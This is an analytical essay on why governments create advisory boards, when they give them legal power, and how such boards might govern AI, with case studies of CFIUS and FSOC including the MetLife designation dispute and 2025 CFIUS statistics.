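Zegart returned to the subject in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), which questions the common belief that presidents appoint commissions to do nothing. According to KPBS (2010), she analysed every presidential commission over a 20-year span. She told the station that presidents use them on "every topic imaginable", from Arctic research to major scandals.

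She sorted commissions by whom they were meant to influence. Agenda commissions address the public and build support for something the president wants to do. Information commissions give officials facts and ideas. What she called political constellation commissions bring together the interests in a policy area to reach a compromise.

Only the first type is mainly about public display, and even there the display is supposed to lead to a policy. Zegart's work therefore weakens the claim that such bodies are mostly for show. It also suggests that people believe this because they remember the commissions that followed scandals and forget the ones on Arctic research. But her categories describe purposes, and a commission created to provide information can still fail to inform anyone. Steven Aftergood, who researches government secrecy, told KPBS that he had shelves of commission reports on the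 subject, going back 50 years, that had led to no change in policy.

Zegart and Sulitzeanu-Kenan disagree partly because they studied different things. She included routine commissions as well as those that followed a crisis, while he looked only at events that might have led to an inquiry. A board that a government announces in the week after an AI incident is more like his cases, and a standing council that prepares an AI strategy is more like hers.

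### Telling the accounts apart

A government may have several of these motives for creating the same board, and officials seldom admit to any of them. But some of a board's visible features fit certain explanations better than others.

| Sign | Account it supports | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement within days of heavy news coverage | Reassurance or blame avoidance | The matter was urgent |
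| Announcement soon after other countries set up boards, with no incident at home | Copying | The government learnt from their experience |
| Seats or vetoes for people who opposed the board | Compromise | They have expertise or powers the board needs |
| Junior delegates, and staff who answer to their home agencies | Agency autonomy | The board is new and has borrowed people |
| Report due shortly after an election | Blame avoidance | The work takes that long |
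| No budget of its own | All five | The next budget will include one |
| Minister decides whether to publish the findings | Blame avoidance | The findings contain secrets |
| Publicity for meetings but none for results | Reassurance or copying | The first results are not ready |

Almost any board founded after an incident will appear while the incident is in the news, so timing is weak evidence that the government was responding to the coverage rather than the harm. A better check is to find an incident that did similar harm but received little coverage. If the government did not create a board after that incident, the coverage probably mattered more than the harm.

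Early drafts of a bill can help explain why a board lacks power. Suppose the first draft gave the board power to stop a test and the final one did not. Removal during negotiations in the legislature supports Moe's explanation, while removal after departments had commented on a private draft supports Wilson's. If no draft contained the power, the government may never have wanted a strong board, and reassurance, copying or blame avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

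Membership lists should include the secretariat, since the people who write a board's papers can shape its conclusions. Hesstvedt and Christensen's study of political and bureaucratic control over more than 400 Norwegian advisory commissions from 1990 to 2017 covered 1,400 secretaries as well as 4,000 members. They expected politicians to have more control over commissions on prominent issues, and the civil service's control to depend on the strength of the ministry.

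The lack of a budget fits all five accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over another. It is more useful for judging a board that claims to gather facts, because somebody has to be paid to gather them.

The American commission on Iraq intelligence shows how these signs can appear together. On 28 January 2004 the weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that he had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Democrats called for an independent investigation. President Bush created a commission nine days later. He set its deadline for 31 March 2005, almost five months after the presidential election, and asked it to examine the work of the intelligence agencies but not how his administration had used that work. The timing, deadline and terms all suggest blame avoidance. Yet the commission severely criticized the agencies, and the White House accepted 70 of its 74 recommendations.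 The signs help explain why a government created a body, but they do not reliably predict what it will achieve.

### First steps and fact-finding

Defenders of weak boards can argue that a government facing a new technology may not know which powers it needs, and that a fact-finding board could help it write a better law. A weak board might also be the most that a legislature will accept at the time. On this view, it is premature to call a board symbolic in its first year.

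The National Security Council gives this argument some support. Congress created it in 1947 to advise the president, and that is still its legal role, but presidents built up its staff until it became a centre of American foreign policy. It could grow because presidents wanted to use it and could expand the staff without asking the departments, so a board that its founder ignores has no prospect of growing in the same way.

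Inquiries have led to real reforms too. After the British inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, the government changed the rules on cremation and on doctors' access to drugs, according to Goodwin and colleagues. The US government adopted many of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, which Aftergood called unusual. But publicity alone doesn't bring change. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed after the riots of 1967, blamed white society for the ghetto, and its report sold more than two million copies. The report embarrassed Johnson and produced no significant change in policy, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011).

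Follow-up often depends on people outside government. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a British research organisation, told the New Statesman (2025) that it falls mostly to survivors and victims to get an inquiry's recommendations carried out, by keeping up pressure through the media. Britain has no legal mechanism to ensure that ministers act on the recommendations. AI incidents may leave no comparable group of victims. After the Hugging Face attack, the obvious injured party was a company, which worked closely with OpenAI on the response.

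The claim that a board is a first step is more believable if its founding document requires a follow-up, for instance by setting a date by which the government must ask for more powers or explain why the board doesn't need them. A fact-finding board also needs the right to obtain information, or the government may know little more by that date than it did when it created the board.

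## When governments give a board power

Governments sometimes give boards real legal power, despite the reasons for keeping them weak. The best-developed explanation of when they do this comes from research on delegation, in which a legislature lets someone else settle the details of a policy. Legislators who delegate gain an agency's knowledge but risk it pursuing aims they don't share.

### Knowledge and differing aims

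The simplest model of delegation places the results of a policy on a line. The legislature's ideal result is 0, and its loss from any other result is the square of the distance from 0. The result depends on the rule and on a shock, which represents the effects of the rule that are hard to foresee. The shock has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so a higher σ means that the effects of rules on the subject are harder to predict.

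An AI example would be a rule on how much hacking ability a model may have before its developer must add safeguards. Legislators who set the threshold today can't know how capable next year's models will be, or how well other companies' defences will work.

The legislature has two options:

- It can write the rule itself. Since it can't foresee the shock, the best it can do is aim for 0, and its expected loss is σ².
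- It can delegate to an agency that observes the shock and adjusts the rule to cancel it. The agency aims for its own ideal result, *b*, so the legislature loses *b*².

The legislature does better by delegating when σ² is greater than *b*². If σ = 3, the legislature's loss from writing the rule itself is 9. Delegating to an agency with *b* = 2 reduces the loss to 4, so the legislature delegates. If the agency has *b* = 4, delegating would raise the loss to 16, so the legislature keeps the decision even though it knows less than the agency.

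Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, built a fuller model in which Congress can also delegate a decision and attach procedures that limit the agency's discretion. They predicted that the executive would get more discretion on subjects that require a lot of information, and less under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. They also predicted more discretion when a congressional committee's views are far from those of Congress as a whole, because other members then have less reason to let the committee write the details. They tested the model on 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress delegated less under divided government, as predicted.

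Uncertainty about AI favours delegation, but the simple model assumes that the agency can observe what the legislature can't. An agency that knew no more than the legislature would aim for its own ideal result and be unable to offset the shock, so the legislature would lose *b*² + σ². With *b* = 2 and σ = 3, that loss is 13, compared with 9 if the legislature wrote the rule itself. Legislators therefore have little reason to empower an AI board that has to learn everything from the companies.

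Distrust of an agency can also lead to a more detailed statute. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, argue that politicians have more reason to write details into a law as their aims diverge from those of the officials who will carry it out. But Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, point out that legislators also need the time and expertise to write the details and enough agreement to pass them. Even then, they may leave the details out if they have an easier way to control the agency.

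Huber and colleagues tested this on laws from 1995 and 1996 that affected Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that states help run for Americans on low incomes. State legislatures relied more on detailed statutes when government was divided and both chambers opposed the governor. More professional legislatures and those with few other means of control also relied more on detailed statutes.

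The length of a board's founding statute is a poor measure of how much power the board has. Legislators may write a long statute to grant broad powers or to restrict a board they distrust, and they may write a short one because they trust the board or because they serve part-time and don't know what else to include.

Agencies also leave many powers unused. Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked federal statutes to the rules that several US agencies produced over forty years. The agencies issued binding rules in response to only about 40% of the authorisations Congress gave them. Some of the rest may have needed no rule, but a legislature that gives a board power can't assume the board will use it.

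### Several agencies in place of one

Giving the decision to a board changes the model in three ways, the first of which concerns aims. If three agencies would choose −1, 2 and 4, and the board decides by majority, the middle agency tends to prevail because neither of the others can win without it. The board then chooses 2, and the legislature's loss is 4.

If two agencies must agree and have equal bargaining strength, they will probably settle halfway between their aims. Suppose the legislature wants 0, one agency would choose −4 and the other would choose 4. Giving either agency the decision alone would leave the legislature with a loss of 16, so with σ = 3 it would delegate to neither. Together the agencies settle at 0. The legislature may therefore give a board a power that it would refuse to give either agency alone.

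Requiring agencies to agree helps the legislature only if their preferences fall on opposite sides of its own. Suppose the legislature prefers a policy of 0, and its loss is the squared distance from that point. If an agency that prefers 2 decides alone, the legislature's loss is 4. If that agency has to agree with another that prefers 4, they settle at 3 and the loss rises to 9.

The second change is that a board can deadlock. Suppose the agencies at −4 and 4 deadlock with probability *q*, and the legislature's loss from having no rule is 25. Its expected loss from the board is then 25*q*, compared with 9 if it writes the rule itself, so the board is better only if it deadlocks less than 36% of the time. The legislature can reduce this risk by writing its own rule into the statute as a fallback. The loss from a deadlock is then 9, so the expected loss from the board is never higher than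 if the legislature had written the rule itself.

The third change is that each agency may know only part of what matters. Suppose that two agencies both aim for 2 and that each can observe half of the uncertainty, 4.5 out of the 9. If one agency decides alone, the loss is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, barely better than with no delegation. If the two share what they know, the loss falls to 4. In an AI incident, an intelligence agency might well know about the attackers while a testing centre knows about the model. The gain from sharing disappears if each agency keeps its information to itself, as agencies that guard their autonomy tend to do.

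### Why lawmakers split power

Legislatures may divide authority between agencies for a reason similar to why the board with opposed members does well in the model. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give the example of vehicle emissions standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants strict standards, while the road safety agency NHTSA is more protective of established car makers. Either agency, deciding alone, would choose a standard that the President, the House and the Senate could not all accept. If the agencies share the decision, they may settle on a standard in between that the President and both chambers prefer to the existing rules. Freeman and Rossi adapt the argument from work by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, and note that the agencies may not reach the bargain lawmakers intended.

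Lawmakers also have self-interested reasons to split authority among agencies. Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies and wants them to have a share of any new authority. In 2009, for example, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that a climate bill put the Department of Agriculture, not the EPA, in charge of certifying farmers' emission cuts. Splitting authority also lets members of Congress take credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they don't oversee for unpopular ones.

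Freeman and Rossi also give reasons that have more to do with the public interest. A second agency is a backup if the first one fails. If the offshore drilling regulator enforced its safety rules poorly, a Coast Guard inspection might still find a dangerous rig. Several agencies are also harder for an industry to capture, because companies have to lobby all of them. But this advantage can disappear on a board that needs unanimity, since a company can block an order by winning over one member.

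Sometimes nobody planned the division of authority between agencies. Congress adds duties over decades, and courts can extend them. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, which created a possible overlap with NHTSA's rules on fuel economy.

The reason power was split among agencies affects how Congress will respond to later attempts to coordinate them. According to Freeman and Rossi, members will resist if the split lets them deliver benefits to their voters. They may welcome coordination if the split was accidental or was a compromise that relied on the agencies bargaining with each other. Many of the powers that matter for AI, such as those over computer crime or consumer fraud, predate frontier models, so their split is at least partly accidental. That should make a coordinating board easier to get through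 Congress than one that takes powers from agencies with loyal committees.

When lawmakers split authority among agencies, they often have to require coordination, because the agencies may otherwise contradict each other or each wait for another to act. In Freeman and Rossi's classification, a law can allow an agency to consult others, require it to consult them or respond publicly to their views, or require another agency's concurrence, which gives that agency a veto. Agencies can also sign agreements or write rules jointly. ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, has recommended improvements to joint rulemaking, interagency agreements and consultation, none of which requires a standing board.

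A statute that makes agencies coordinate can cause friction with the president. In *Congress's Agency Coordination*, Shah (2018) argues that such laws may blur accountability within the executive branch and give ordinary agencies some of the independence of a regulatory commission. She recommends presidential oversight or, better still, involving the president in the coordination from the start. A president who wants control may therefore prefer to create an AI board by executive order, although such a board will usually have less power over companies than one created by statute.

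### Control through procedure

Legislators who can't make an agency's decisions themselves can still control how it makes them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast developed this argument in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). Close supervision is expensive, and punishing an agency afterwards may not undo what it did. Legislators can instead require the agency to announce what it is considering, accept comments and support its decision with evidence. This gives the people affected time to complain, and their complaints alert legislators before the decision is final.

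Procedures can also favour one side. A law might require an agency to consult a particular group, or make one group prove its case with data that only its opponents have. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast called this "stacking the deck". If it works, the groups that won the fight over the law keep their advantage for years without legislators having to intervene.

Consultation rules don't always favour the groups a law was meant to help. Steven Balla tested the argument that they do in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), using a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. The agency in charge had to invite comments on its plans, and it was more responsive to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. Balla notes that Congress may still have influenced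 the agency in other ways. His evidence concerns a single reform, but it gives a reason to check who uses a board's consultation process. Developers would probably be the most active participants in an AI board's consultations, since they have the most staff and the most at stake.

Procedural controls also work badly in emergencies. A board that has only hours to stop a rogue AI agent can't publish a proposal and wait for comments. Legislators who rely on procedure to control agencies therefore have a reason to withhold emergency powers from a board, even if they are willing to let it write reporting rules.

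### Whether crises produce power

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the common assumption that a bad enough incident will force a government to act. He defined focusing events as sudden, relatively rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He used news coverage and congressional testimony to compare how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the political agenda.

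An event's effect on policy depended on who was ready to use it. After each earthquake, an organised community of scientists and engineers argued for better preparation. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, which led to less discussion of policy even though they struck often. On nuclear power, two hostile camps drew opposite lessons from the same accident.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the clearest case of a disaster that led Congress to grant decision power. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress, which had argued over oil spill bills for well over a decade, passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The Act requires the President to direct all federal, state and private efforts to clean up a spill that seriously threatens public health or welfare. The Coast Guard and the EPA carry out this duty. The Act gives the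 government emergency power over a private company, which an AI containment order would also require.

The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout in the Gulf of Mexico released more than ten times as much oil, but Congress never passed a comparable law. The House passed a drilling safety bill that summer, but the Senate did not. The Interior Department reorganised its drilling regulator under powers it already had. Comparing two spills can't establish the cause, but it suggests that the amount of harm matters less than whether lawmakers have a bill ready and the votes to pass it.

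Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) used a dataset of about fifty national security commissions since the early 1980s, along with case studies, to examine how far the government adopted the commissions' main proposals. Commissions that followed a crisis led to more reform than the others. Tama argued that a crisis makes politicians willing to change something, and that a commission with members from both parties can then give them a proposal they trust.

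The 9/11 Commission is his best-known case. Its July 2004 report recommended a single head for the country's intelligence agencies, and the crisis led Congress to create the post of Director of National Intelligence that December. But the Defense Department and its allies in Congress fought to keep control of the department's large intelligence agencies, and the final law required the President to respect the existing legal responsibilities of department heads. As a result, the new office did not get full command of the agencies it was supposed to lead.

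Tama's dataset compares commissions only with each other, so it can't show how often a crisis leads to reform when nobody appoints a commission. It also measures whether proposals were adopted, and adopting a proposal needn't involve new legal powers.

Delegation theory helps explain why crises have mixed results. Huber and colleagues note that a chief executive should accept any bill that improves on the status quo, and that the range of such bills may be large after an outside shock. A serious AI incident makes the status quo look worse, so both strong and weak boards become easier to pass, and a weak one may be all that lawmakers can agree on while the incident is still in the news.

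The Hugging Face attack only partly fits Birkland's definition. OpenAI's staff had a warning weeks before the public learnt of the company's role, and stolen credentials produce less striking images than oil on a beach. But the attack had an identifiable cause, which makes it easier to say which power might have prevented it.

### What companies want

Companies have reason to resist a board that can give orders, because a stop order can delay a product while competitors continue, and a demand for logs can expose trade secrets. If an industry can't prevent such a board, it may still try to limit the board's powers or secure a right of appeal that suspends its orders.

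The same companies may support a national body if the alternative is a different rule in every state. American car makers faced this choice in 2009, when California wanted its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and other states planned to follow. The Obama administration negotiated a national programme under which the EPA and NHTSA would write their standards together and California would accept cars that met them. The car makers backed the programme and agreed to drop their lawsuits against California's rules, accepting stricter federal standards in return for a single set of rules.

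Freeman and Rossi discuss the programme as one example of joint policymaking. As a White House adviser, Freeman had worked on several of the initiatives in the article, so she knew them well but had a stake in their reputation.

In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted their customers, the large meatpackers accepted federal inspection because it could restore confidence in American meat at home and abroad, but they fought over who would pay for it. The Meat Inspection Act let government inspectors condemn meat and had taxpayers cover the cost of inspection.

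AI developers already have to deal with California's SB 53 and the European AI Act, and each new state law adds to the work. A national board would be attractive to them if its founding statute pre-empted (overrode) state laws, but much less so otherwise, because it would be one more regulator. Large developers might also accept costly safety requirements that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

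A company's stated support for a national AI board is weak evidence of how much power it would accept. Its comments on a draft bill are better evidence, especially those on whether the board could stop a test or inspect logs. If a company supports pre-emption but opposes both powers, it may end up with fewer rules than it has now, under a board that can't enforce new ones.

### Conditions that favour a board with power

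The table lists six conditions that should help a board gain decision power or use it well. Each has at least one notable exception, so meeting all six improves a board's chances but doesn't guarantee either outcome.

| Condition | Predicted result | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with a known cause | Lawmakers can identify the missing power and grant it | After *Deepwater Horizon*, Congress passed no major drilling safety law |
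| A statute | The board can bind companies, and its powers outlast the president who signed the law | White House review of new regulations has rested on executive orders since 1981 and still holds up agencies' rules |
| No agency able to act alone | Lawmakers create a joint body because each agency holds only part of the knowledge or authority | Some 15 federal agencies share responsibility for American food safety, with no board that can direct them |
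| A chair with the leader's backing | Agencies attend, share information and accept the chair's rulings | Tom Ridge, a close ally of President Bush, became homeland security adviser in 2001 but couldn't make departments accept his plan to merge border agencies |
| Independent information | The board can make its own judgement and has less need to rely on the company's account | Before the 2008 crisis, US regulators had examiners inside the largest banks and still failed to rein them in |
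| Industry support | A law passes sooner, probably with pre-emption or narrower powers | The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers despite the shipping industry's objections |

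## Two boards with legal power: foreign investment and financial stability

The US Treasury Secretary chairs two multi-agency boards with legal power over private companies: the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). CFIUS handled 347 foreign investment cases in 2025, while FSOC last voted to put a company under Federal Reserve supervision in December 2014. Since both boards have statutory power and the same chair, neither factor explains why only CFIUS uses its power regularly.

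### How CFIUS got its power

President Ford created CFIUS on 7 May 1975 through *Executive Order 11858* (National Archives, 1975). Oil-exporting countries were buying American assets with their new wealth, and some members of Congress wanted to restrict foreign investment. According to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2017), the aim was to "dissuade Congress" from acting. Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* notes that for more than a decade the committee monitored investment but had no means of enforcement. This fits the theory that governments create boards for reassurance, although CFIUS was meant to reassure Congress more than the public.

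In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker that supplied the American military. Fujitsu gave up after several Cabinet members objected, but the President had no clear power to stop such a purchase without declaring an emergency. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the President block a foreign acquisition that threatened national security. President Reagan gave CFIUS the job of reviewing deals for him.

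In 2006 Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, was buying a British firm with operations at six American ports, and CFIUS had cleared the deal. Members of both parties protested, and the company agreed to sell the American operations. The House then approved a bill to reform CFIUS by 423 votes to 0 (Jackson, 2008, *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*). The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 wrote CFIUS into statute, so a president could no longer abolish it by order. The Act also confirmed the committee's power to impose and enforce conditions on a deal, and required the Treasury to name a lead agency for each case.

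Congress began paying more attention to CFIUS again in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Its main worry was Chinese investment in American technology companies. CFIUS could review only deals involving foreign control, but a minority stake could give an investor access to sensitive technology without control. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 let CFIUS review some minority investments and property purchases and suspend deals during a review. It also made filing compulsory for certain deals.

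CFIUS had no power to stop purchases in its first 13 years but later gained it, so its history gives some support to people who defend weak boards as a first step. But nothing in the 1975 order led to the later powers. Congress added them after particular deals showed lawmakers what the government couldn't do or hadn't done.

### A case from filing to decision

The annual report that CFIUS sent to Congress for 2025 sets out the current procedure.

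1. **Filing.** Most companies file voluntarily. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires. A buyer that doesn't file may therefore have to sell the business years later, whereas a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor" from further review in almost all circumstances.
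2. **Review.** CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice. The lead agency is one with relevant expertise, such as the Defense Department when the target supplies weapons.
3. **Investigation.** If CFIUS needs longer, it can investigate for up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances.
4. **Mitigation.** CFIUS can agree conditions with the companies or impose them. It might restrict who can see certain data, keep a factory in the United States or require a security officer whom the government approves. The Treasury and at least one other agency then monitor compliance.
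5. **Interim order.** CFIUS can impose temporary measures before it finishes a case. In 2012 it ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to stop building wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama's order to sell them came about two months later.
6. **Referral.** If conditions would not be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. Only he can ban it or order a sale.

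CFIUS works by consensus, but a single agency can't end a case by disagreeing, because a split sends the deal to the President. CFIUS split over Nippon Steel's proposed purchase of US Steel in December 2024, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal in June, with a security agreement that gave the government a say in some of US Steel's decisions. The politics had changed more than the facts of the deal, so companies can still be unable to predict the outcome even when a rule settles deadlocks.

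### The CFIUS record in 2025

The 347 cases were 140 declarations and 207 notices. CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice in 36. The table shows what happened to the notices. Some appear in more than one row, and the many that CFIUS cleared without conditions have no row of their own.

| Step or outcome | Notices filed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CFIUS opened an investigation | 114 |
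| Companies withdrew and filed again | 51 |
| CFIUS cleared the deal with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Companies abandoned the deal over CFIUS's concerns or terms | 7 |
| Companies abandoned the deal for commercial reasons | 3 |
| The President banned the deal | 2 |

Companies can restart the clock by withdrawing a notice and filing again, so a review can last longer than the deadlines suggest. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025. Companies usually refiled after CFIUS told them their deal posed a risk, to get more time to consider CFIUS's terms. The clock also stops when government funding lapses, and such lapses suspended the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS also reported staff shortages.

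CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 79 visits and five civil penalties for 2024. In 2025 CFIUS imposed no monetary penalties even where it found breaches, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends*. Staff shortages may explain the drop in visits, but so could a lighter approach to enforcement. CFIUS does have the power to punish companies. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking a mitigation agreement.

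CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties did not file with it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. It may still miss some risky deals, and nobody outside the government can tell how many.

### How FSOC designates a company

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Two years earlier, AIG, an insurer that the Federal Reserve did not supervise, had nearly collapsed and needed a government rescue. FSOC's ten voting members are the heads of nine federal bodies and an independent insurance expert. It can designate a non-bank company if the company's financial distress, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter rules for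 it, such as capital requirements.

A designation needs votes from two thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary can therefore veto any designation, and because the Secretary serves the President, a president who dislikes designations can prevent them all through this one appointment.

FSOC designated four non-bank companies under this power: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife (Paul, Weiss). The process was slow, as MetLife's case shows. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) describes how FSOC first screened companies using public and regulatory data, then analysed a smaller group, all without telling them. FSOC notified MetLife in July 2013 that the company had reached the third stage. Staff met with MetLife 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. FSOC proposed designation in September 2014,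 held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 for designation in December, 17 months after the notification.

### MetLife's court victory

MetLife was the only one of the four to sue. Under Dodd-Frank, a court may overturn a designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", so judges normally defer to an agency that has considered the relevant facts and explained its decision. Judge Rosemary Collyer nevertheless rescinded MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016, for two reasons.

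An agency may change its policy, but Collyer found that FSOC had departed from its 2012 guidance while insisting that it had changed nothing. The guidance grouped the factors FSOC would consider under six headings. Three of them, including debt and existing regulation, were meant to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed the distress and considered only what damage would follow. Collyer found that FSOC had also abandoned the guidance's definition of a threat as something severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy".

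Collyer's other reason was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court had faulted the EPA for ignoring costs.

The decision is open to criticism. The statute concerns what a company's distress "could" do, and its list of factors does not mention the cost of designation. AIG had looked healthy until shortly before its rescue, so a board that waits for signs of distress may act too late. FSOC also had little basis for calculating costs, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its rules for insurers. But these arguments are weaker against the complaint about vulnerability than against the one about cost, because FSOC had written the guidance itself and could have amended it openly before the vote.

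The judge accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation, and her order left FSOC's power over other companies intact.

### From four companies to none

FSOC ended GE Capital's designation in June 2016. Its parent, General Electric, had decided the year before to sell most of the company and had said it wanted the designation to end. The government appealed the MetLife ruling, and Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* predicted that a new administration would be in office before a decision came. The Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. FSOC ended AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018.

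The rules for designation have since changed with each administration. In 2019 FSOC decided to look first at risky activities across a market and to designate individual companies only as a later resort. It reversed this in November 2023. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Extra steps in the proposal would generally give a company 180 days to fix a problem before designation and require FSOC to assess how likely the company was to fail and whether the benefits of designation justified the costs (FindKnowDo, *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*). The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) shows that the guidance was still unfinished in July, when FSOC discussed the public comments.

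In July 2026 the inspectors general of FSOC's member agencies published CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). They found that FSOC's committee on designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were watching for risks, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

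FSOC shows that a board can have staff, money and regular meetings while its main power goes unused. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026) reports that on 29 September the council discussed market conditions, fraud and bank regulation, and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next fiscal year.

### The test sheet for both boards

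| Entry | CFIUS: whether a foreign purchase may go ahead | FSOC: whether a non-bank company needs stricter supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The President for a ban; CFIUS for conditions and interim orders | FSOC for the designation; the Federal Reserve for the rules that follow |
| Legal source | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act |
| Trigger | A filing, or a member agency's belief that an unfiled deal may raise security concerns | FSOC's own finding that the company could threaten financial stability |
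| Voting rule | Consensus, with splits going to the President | Two thirds, including the Treasury Secretary |
| Default | Most deals may legally close, but without safe harbor | The company stays outside Federal Reserve supervision |
| Penalty | A forced sale, or a fine that can reach the value of the deal | Federal Reserve enforcement if the company breaks the rules |
| Appeal | Courts can't review the President's decision, but can require a fair procedure | A federal court can rescind the designation, which stays in force meanwhile |

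The fair-procedure entry comes from the Ralls case. In 2014 an appeals court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply.

CFIUS uses its power. FSOC is harder to judge, because a power it doesn't use may still work as a threat. GE Capital's shrinkage suggests that designation could change a company's plans, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance. But the Federal Reserve had to support money market funds in March 2020, when investors rushed to withdraw from them, and FSOC designated no fund afterwards. Defenders of the activities-based approach can reply that designating one fund would not have stopped a run on the whole market.

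When FSOC deals with an activity instead of a company, it gives up decision power and can only recommend rules to the responsible agency, which must adopt them or explain in writing why not. These recommendations can still influence regulation. In 2012 FSOC proposed such recommendations on money market funds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its rules in 2014.

### Why one power fell idle

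Both boards met the same three of the six conditions that should favour a board with power. Each had a statute, each followed harm or a threat that lawmakers could identify, and each covered a subject that no single agency could handle alone. These conditions help explain why Congress granted the powers, but not why only one board still uses them.

The chair's standing doesn't explain it either, since the Treasury Secretary chairs both boards, but he wants different things from them. In the CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent argues for addressing risky practices across markets before singling out individual companies, while CFIUS is adding staff to find unfiled deals. But the Biden administration made no designations, even though it favoured making them easier. It may have run out of time, because its new guidance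 came only 14 months before it left office, and MetLife's case had taken 17 months from notification to vote.

Independent information is a weak explanation for the difference between the two boards. CFIUS can use intelligence assessments and in 2025 gained a technical office of scientists and engineers. But FSOC's members include the country's main financial regulators, and its problem in the MetLife case was how it used its evidence.

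The two boards differ more in industry support. Foreign buyers benefit from CFIUS clearance because it protects them from a forced sale later. A company under FSOC review can expect only burdens, so it has good reason to resist. The companies with the most to lose from FSOC review are also large American employers, while many of those that CFIUS restricts are foreign and have less support in Congress.

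The defeat in court, which none of the six conditions covers, surely made FSOC more cautious. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ruling concerned one company and FSOC could have followed its guidance and weighed costs the next time. How cases begin seems at least as important. Companies bring cases to CFIUS, which the statute then requires to answer by a deadline. FSOC has to choose a company, begin a dispute with it and pursue the case for more than a year. If FSOC does nothing, it has no missed deadline to explain.

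### The President and the waiting deals

A sceptic could say that CFIUS has little power of its own, and that companies obey it because the President can ban their deal or undo it after it closes.

The first part is right about bans but incomplete. CFIUS can impose conditions and interim orders itself, and it imposed interim measures in two cases in 2025. Presidents also rarely have to step in. They issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, or about 0.4%. In 2025, companies abandoned seven notices over CFIUS's concerns or terms, compared with two presidential bans. Some of those companies no doubt gave up because they expected a ban, but the agencies' judgement was enough to end each case. In its first 13 years, CFIUS had presidential support but no statute, and it achieved much less.

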